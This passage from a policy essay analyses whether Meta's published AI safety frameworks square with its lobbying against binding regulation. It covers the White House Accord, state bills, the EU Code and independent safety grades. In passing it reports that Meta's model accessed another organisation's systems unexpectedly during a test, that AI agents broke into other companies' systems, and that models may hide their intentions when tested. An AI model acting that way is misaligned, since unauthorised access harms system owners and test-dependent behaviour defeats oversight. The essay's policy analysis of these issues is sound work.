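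The calculation leaves out executives' consciences, their reputations, and the fact that they would have to live in the world after a catastrophe, all of which might make a real company more careful. It also leaves out public benefits beyond the firm's earnings, which might justify a release that looks bad in the table. But it overstates how well liability deters, because it assumes that a court would always trace the harm to the right model and make the developer pay. If the chance of that were only 50%, the firm's expected loss would fall to $0.75 billion. Tracing the harm may be especially difficult with open weights. Meta had also resisted legal responsibility for other people's misuse of its models when it opposed SB 1047, so in September it was relying on a deterrent it had earlier tried to limit.

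### From a proposed regulator to the White House Accord

Between the essay and the post, the White House was considering a national AI regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes the options still under discussion in early September. One was modelled on FINRA, the body that brokerage firms fund to supervise their own industry under US securities law. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood studios run for films.

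Zuckerberg raised concerns about the regulator in a call with President Trump in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report that Constantin cites. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), drawing on Business Insider, gives a milder account. In that version, Trump initiated the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. This account comes from an unnamed White House official, so it is uncertain how far Zuckerberg's objections went. If he objected to the FINRA model, he was resisting an industry-funded regulator, which would be a much milder form of oversight than the European Commission's.

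Constantin sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after industry contacts the administration. The timing fits this pattern but doesn't prove that the contact caused the change, since Trump already favoured light regulation.

The accord that followed was voluntary, and Zuckerberg was its main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner in late September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and that Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a lunch at the White House on 29 September, where the executives agreed to it. Five people familiar with the meeting described his role to Politico, and Meta declined to comment.

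The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for four layers of safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises them as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch.

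The Accord includes two ideas from the August essay, a role for the board and an industry-wide version of Meta's own process. It goes further than the 2026 Framework on audits, because under the Framework Meta brings in outside experts only where it finds this appropriate. Zuckerberg was willing to coordinate with his rivals two weeks after telling them that each lab could act alone. This suggests that he saw some value in common standards, though it does not contradict what he told them, since the companies agreed on checks and did not promise to slow down.

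Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

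### The December deadlines

The original Accord had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and they agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in December 2026, quotes the White House statement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the same commitments in a table.

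| Date | What each company will do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its powers over a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How demanding the controls will be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are adequate |
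| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Meta's model had already accessed another organisation's systems in this way during a test earlier in the year.

An auditor could make a real difference if Meta gives it access to unreleased models, test records and staff, and lets it publish its findings. If it checks only that Meta has a procedure, it will learn very little about whether the procedure works. Meta will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, as is normal in financial auditing. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards and answer to a regulator if they do the job badly, and the Accord provides neither detailed standards nor a regulator for Meta's auditor.

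### Congress and the question of enforcement

The administration may go further than the Accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Meta's response to a binding version of a text that Zuckerberg drafted would be better evidence of its position than its signature on the voluntary one.

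Congress was also considering the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year, argued that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, as Platformer reported. Zuckerberg takes no position on this or any other bill in his August essay or September post.

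His principles suggest which federal laws he could accept. A law requiring companies to be able to switch off models on their own servers need not delay a release, so his case against slowing down gives him little reason to oppose it. The same requirement would be a serious problem for open weights if it covered copies that other people had downloaded. A bill that made every developer wait for a regulator's approval would conflict directly with the essay. A bill that required labs to share unfinished models with the government would make his own proposal law, though he seems to prefer a flexible arrangement to a fixed requirement.

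Meta's political spending at the state level is easier to interpret. By August 2026 it had created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million during the year, according to Platformer, citing the New York Times. If Meta opposes state laws because it wants a single national standard, it could be expected to say which national law it would support.

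As of early December 2026, the promises and rules that apply to Meta differ greatly in their legal force.

| Promise or rule | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord and its deadlines | No regulator or court has a power to enforce them under the Accord | Critics and the White House can embarrass the company |
| The board's role in releases | The directors, once they have the power | Refuse to approve the criteria, or object to a release |
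| Meta's published framework | California's attorney general, if SB 53 covers Meta | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU AI Act's safety duties | The European Commission | Restrict a model, or fine Meta up to 3% of its worldwide turnover |
| General duties not to injure others | People who have suffered harm | Sue for damages afterwards |

Nobody can penalise Meta under the Accord if it has not hired an auditor by 31 December, though falsely claiming to have hired one might break general laws against deception.

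## Does Meta reject the risk, the enforcement or something else?

There are at least four possible explanations for why Meta publishes limits on its own AI models while campaigning against laws that would enforce such limits. They lead to different predictions about what Meta would write, sign and oppose.

- Disbelief: Meta does not think AI could cause a catastrophe. Its framework should then cost it nothing, and its lobbyists should tell legislators that the danger is imaginary.
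- Self-policing: Meta accepts the risk but wants no outsider to judge or punish it. It should then write serious rules for itself and oppose every binding law, even one that only holds it to its own text.
- Selective acceptance: Meta tolerates outside rules unless they delay releases, burden open weights or vary by state. It should then treat laws differently according to what they require.
- Reputation or compliance: the frameworks exist to reassure the public or satisfy a law. They should then change when deadlines and laws change, and contain little that nobody asked for.

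More than one of these can be true. A company could accept some laws and also write its framework with those laws in mind.

| Case | Disbelief | Self-policing | Selective acceptance | Reputation or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Framework | Against: eight threat scenarios | Fits: no outsider can block a release | No test: no law was at issue | Fits: published a week before the Paris summit |
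| SB 1047 | Mixed: Meta said the necessary tests did not exist | Fits: Meta opposed the bill | Fits: developers answered for some altered copies | No test: Meta had no framework yet |
| EU Code | Against: Kaplan did not dispute the risks | Fits: a regulator would have examined Meta's limits | Mixed: outside testing, but no wait for approval | Against: signing would have made compliance easier |
| SB 53 | Against: praise for a law on catastrophic risk | Against: praise for a law with penalties | Mixed: no release ban, but a state law | Fits: the praise came after the signature |
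| Ban on state AI laws | No test: it covered far more than catastrophes | Fits: it would probably have blocked SB 53 | Fits: Meta disliked a patchwork of rules | No test: no framework was at issue |
| 2026 Framework | Against: Meta added loss of control | Fits: Meta's own officers assign the risk level | Mixed: summaries for authorities, "as appropriate" | Fits: ten words in common with SB 53 |
| Muse Spark | Against: a high rating as a precaution | Fits: Meta's officers made the decision | No test: no outside rule blocked the release | Mixed: a strict rating that stopped nothing |
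| August 2026 essay | Mixed: real dangers, but biology can wait for examples | Mixed: early government access, but no veto | Fits: opposition to even a month's delay | Fits: a role for the board, with no date |
| White House Accord | Against: Meta agreed to safety controls | Fits: no regulator can enforce it | Fits: national, with no waiting period | Fits: a public pledge without a penalty |

Disbelief in the risk explains Meta's behavior least well. If Meta thought the danger was imaginary, it had little reason to rate Muse Spark high risk when open models already matched it on most of the relevant tests. Meta's lobbyists also focused mainly on the bills' tests, liability and scope, and mostly didn't dispute the danger itself.

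Only SB 53 counts against the self-policing explanation, and that evidence is thin, because it is one favourable statement from a spokesperson about a law that had already passed. Selective acceptance explains the statement better. But it allows three separate exceptions, so it could fit almost any objection Meta might raise, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why Meta spoke favourably of SB 53, which is a state law, or why it rejected the EU Code, which neither varies between member states nor makes a developer wait for permission. If Meta said whether it supported a federal bill with real penalties, its answer would help distinguish between the two explanations.

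### Yann LeCun and the company's view of the risk

People who think Meta dismisses catastrophic risk usually cite Yann LeCun, who was its chief AI scientist when it signed the Seoul commitments. Four months earlier, he had told TIME that the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence was "preposterous". Fortune (2024) counted him among the critics of SB 1047. In September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, he wrote that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he attributed this to their inexperience and to their wildly overestimating how far ahead their employers were. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who had endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies warned about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

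LeCun's argument about timing helps explain how someone could doubt the risk and still make a safety promise. A person who thinks dangerous models are a long way off can easily promise to withhold them, because he doesn't expect to have to. He would still oppose a law, because its audits and paperwork would begin at once. LeCun also had an objection that doesn't depend on timing. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his warning that regulating AI research could lead to "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies turn the rules to their own advantage.

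But LeCun did not set Meta's policy. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts that he argued for releasing Llama 2 openly in weekly debates among Meta's leaders, and that Zuckerberg made the decision. By mid-2025 they disagreed in public about where the technology was going. Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", while Quartz pointed out that LeCun had spent years arguing that current methods could not match even an animal's intelligence.

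LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, so his later statements are his own. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* says he had spent twelve years there, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and that Meta would remain a partner of his new company, which Smith (2025) identifies as AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him on the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right that the incidents were preventable, that is a reason to require better sandboxes.

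Zuckerberg's own remarks are better evidence of what the company believed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation and grades companies on safety, collects several of them in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It quotes him saying in 2024 that the focus on bioweapons "makes a lot of sense", but calling deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". The 2025 Framework likewise included weapons but left out loss of control. Meta therefore took catastrophic risks from weapons seriously but was sceptical about loss of control.

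In 2026, Meta added loss of control to the risks its framework covers. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since its leadership changed in 2025. Before Alexandr Wang joined Meta, he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt wrote in a paper that superintelligence could enable "rogue actors to engineer bioweapons". LeCun's departure, Wang's arrival, SB 53 and Meta's more capable models all came within about a year, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the change.

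### Following a rule and opposing a law

A company can have honest reasons to follow a rule and oppose a law that requires it. The best reason is that it may need to change the rule. Meta dropped "uniquely enable" as its main test after fourteen months, and the new test covers dangerous models that the old one would have missed. If a legislature had written the old wording into law in 2025, Meta might have had to keep using it.

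Enforcement may also make companies promise less. If a court can hold a developer to its published thresholds, the company's lawyers have reason to remove any it might miss. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has a compliance framework for the law and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so that the policy can go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. This leaves room for more ambitious promises, but the law doesn't enforce them.

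There are also doubts about the regulators who would enforce the rules. A regulator would have to judge whether a model that hides its intentions in a test would also do so in ordinary use, which is difficult even for specialists. It would have to compete for those specialists with companies that pay far more. Having several regulators could also multiply the work for companies. A company that must report an incident in California within 15 days may also have to report it to Brussels within two days if it has signed the Code.

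None of this makes a voluntary promise reliable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that people can gain by giving up options, because others then have reason to believe their promises. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that a policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when it has to carry it out, so people who expect the government to reconsider will not rely on it. A lab that can rewrite its own threshold has a similar problem, which competition makes worse.

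Suppose two labs have each built a model that exceeds its safety threshold. The table gives one lab's profit in billions of dollars. The other lab faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back | 8 | 2 |
| The lab releases | 10 | 4 |

The lab earns $2 billion more by releasing its model, whatever its rival does. But if both labs release their models for this reason, each earns $4 billion instead of the $8 billion it would have earned if both had kept their promises. These figures exclude any harm the models do.

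A penalty changes the outcome if the lab expects it to cost more than $2 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to do that alone. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for breaching its duties on general-purpose models, about $4.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue, would be enough if the lab thought it had more than about a 41% chance of paying in full. Damage to the lab's reputation could have the same effect if customers and investors cared enough.

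Both labs in this example would be better off under a law that bound them equally, so a company that means to keep its promise has a selfish reason to want one. If it opposes such a law, it may object to the details, expect to win the race, or doubt that it would really hold back. It may also think that the law would not bind a foreign rival, in which case the lab that obeys earns $2 billion while the rival earns $10 billion. This last objection is Meta's best answer, and it matches Zuckerberg's worry about China. But it only supports a national or international rule over a Californian one, and gives no reason to prefer having no rule.

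In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme without penalties that American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. A few AI labs under constant scrutiny may behave better than a large number of chemical companies, but outsiders can measure pollution far more easily than the risk from an unreleased model.

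The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The criticism applies less strongly to Meta, because its April rewrite tightened some conditions and loosened others.

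Anthropic gave the same concern as its reason for supporting SB 53, writing that the law prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies, though companies can still abandon them openly. In the year SB 53 took effect, Anthropic drew the panel's harshest criticism for replacing its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one.

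A law could preserve more flexibility than Meta's objections imply. For example, it could let a company tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for models it had not yet begun to train. Meta could then have corrected its 2025 test, but could not have loosened the limits for a model that had just failed. SB 53 already lets companies choose their own thresholds, so the need for flexibility is a poor reason to oppose it, and Meta did not oppose it publicly. That need is a stronger objection to the parts of SB 1047 that would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement.

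### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed the Seoul commitments and wrote safety frameworks, but their positions on regulation differ. So having a framework doesn't make a company welcome regulation, nor does opposing regulation show that its framework is empty.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed | Signed | Endorsed |
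| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to defer to federal and global rules | Signed | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group that represents it opposed the bill | Signed | A trade group to which it belongs opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed | No public opposition, then praise | Refused | A trade group to which it belongs opposed the bill |

The Future of Life Institute is the source for most of the positions on American bills, but it contradicts itself about OpenAI. It lists no public stance on SB 53 in its table, yet says in its findings that the company opposed the bill. The contradiction probably comes from OpenAI's letter to Newsom, in which the company warned against a "patchwork of state rules" and asked California to harmonise with other frameworks. OpenAI was arguing against a separate Californian law, whether or not it called this opposition.

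Meta's campaign against SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence about Meta in particular. Three of the four companies opposed the bill, and two of those three later signed the Code, which includes outside evaluations and reports to a regulator. A company can evidently oppose a strict law without rejecting all outside scrutiny.

Meta was the only one of the four companies to sign no part of the Code. Its preference for open weights can't explain this alone, because Mistral and IBM also release open weights and they signed. Hostility between American technology companies and Brussels can't either, since Google signed despite its own long disputes with the Commission. Meta may have been more willing than Google to fight in public, or may have had more to lose from the copyright chapter. Neither possibility has much to do with catastrophic risk, and neither explains why Meta, unlike xAI, also refused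 the safety chapter.

In the White House Accord, Meta agreed to hire an auditor voluntarily, while Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta and Google, opposed SB 315. In New York, three groups affiliated with Meta opposed the RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models. This looks like a preference for self-policing, but a trade group speaks for many companies and may object to parts of a bill unrelated to audits. Membership also lets a company benefit from the group's opposition without defending it.

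Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that has a framework and wants outsiders to enforce some of it. In 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly, whereas Meta created its committees in its own name.

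Anthropic's support for regulation may also be self-interested. It markets itself as the careful lab, so a law that requires what it already does costs it little and may cost its rivals more. LeCun warned about this kind of regulatory capture. But his warning applies poorly to SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties and requires Meta to produce a document it had already written.

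### Independent grades for the framework

If Meta wrote its framework mainly for show, outside reviewers should find the text respectable and Meta's conduct weaker. The Future of Life Institute grades both, which allows a rough check.

Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reproduces the 2024 results, in which Meta scored lowest of six companies, with 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Meta had not yet published a framework and got an F in that category. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed it in a lower group, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the Summer 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with 1.32, a D+. The top three companies scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01.

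For that edition, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey, which Meta completed. Seven experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise, using fixed descriptions of good practice and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
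|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

Meta received its best grade for its framework and lower grades for its conduct. The reviewers praised the framework's threat modelling and found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. The gap between the grades is consistent with a framework written partly for appearances. But the gap is small, and the grade for current harms includes failures to protect children, which have little to do with a framework for catastrophic risk.

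Several criticisms of the framework identify real gaps in its text. Reviewers objected that Meta narrows the range of risks it counts, does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over releases. The complaint about thresholds is too sweeping, since the 2026 Framework contains several numbers, though experts still make most of the important judgements. Zuckerberg's promise about the board came two months after the review's evidence cutoff. Meta's framework lists controlled uplift trials with people among its tests, but the reviewers noted that no company had run one on the flagship model under review.

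The overall grade is poor evidence about whether Meta's lobbying matches its promises, because one indicator measures a company's stance on safety legislation, so the lobbying itself could lower the grade. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 1047, although the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The grade for the framework alone is more useful. It is broadly consistent with the ranking by Stelling and colleagues, who had placed the 2025 version fourth of twelve, but the two assessments aren't fully independent, since the institute borrowed its framework indicators from SaferAI.

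### The charge of a race to the bottom

Yank-Jacobs (2026) thinks Zuckerberg will use Meta's new strength in AI to push safety standards down (*Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, The Argument). Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its high standards force competitors to match them. This strategy works only if no strong rival can gain by being less careful. For years Meta was too far behind to be such a rival, but Muse Wonder put it among the leading developers.

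Yank-Jacobs supports this mostly with Zuckerberg's record at Facebook. In 2018 Zuckerberg promised to police abuse on the platform more actively, but by 2019 he was warning that platforms took too much responsibility for what people could say. Yank-Jacobs also finds it odd that Meta defends decentralised power when, by his figures, it is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. He allows that the August essay could be either cynical cover for Meta's interests or a sincere mistake.

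Zuckerberg's changes of mind are a good reason not to rely on his essay and an even stronger reason to want enforcement, because a law applies whether or not he is sincere. They are weaker evidence of how Meta handles its models. Muse Spark 1.1 gave safe answers about biological weapons far more often than GPT-5.5, the opposite of what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

The strongest defence of Meta starts from the concentration of power, which many safety proposals neglect. Griffin and Wagner quote Zuckerberg objecting to the idea that AI is too dangerous for all but a few to control. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with his goal but calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. On this defence, Meta takes catastrophe seriously but counts a monopoly on AI as one possible cause. Platformer objects that this turns safety into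 a matter of who holds power, when the more basic problem is whether people can control the systems at all.

Meta's defenders can also point to its rivals. Zuckerberg delayed Meta's agent unilaterally, and in September he predicted that any lab neglecting alignment would fall behind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can". But the labs that talk about slowing down have set heavy conditions for doing so. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped too, and that neither had offered to go first. When Meta delayed its agent alone, even over something as ordinary as an assistant's security, it did something those statements did not commit anyone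 to do.

The release of Muse Spark Open is better evidence for Yank-Jacobs than Facebook's history is. Meta released the weights of this powerful model before it published the full evaluation report, and a competitor that wants to release quickly can now cite that as a precedent.
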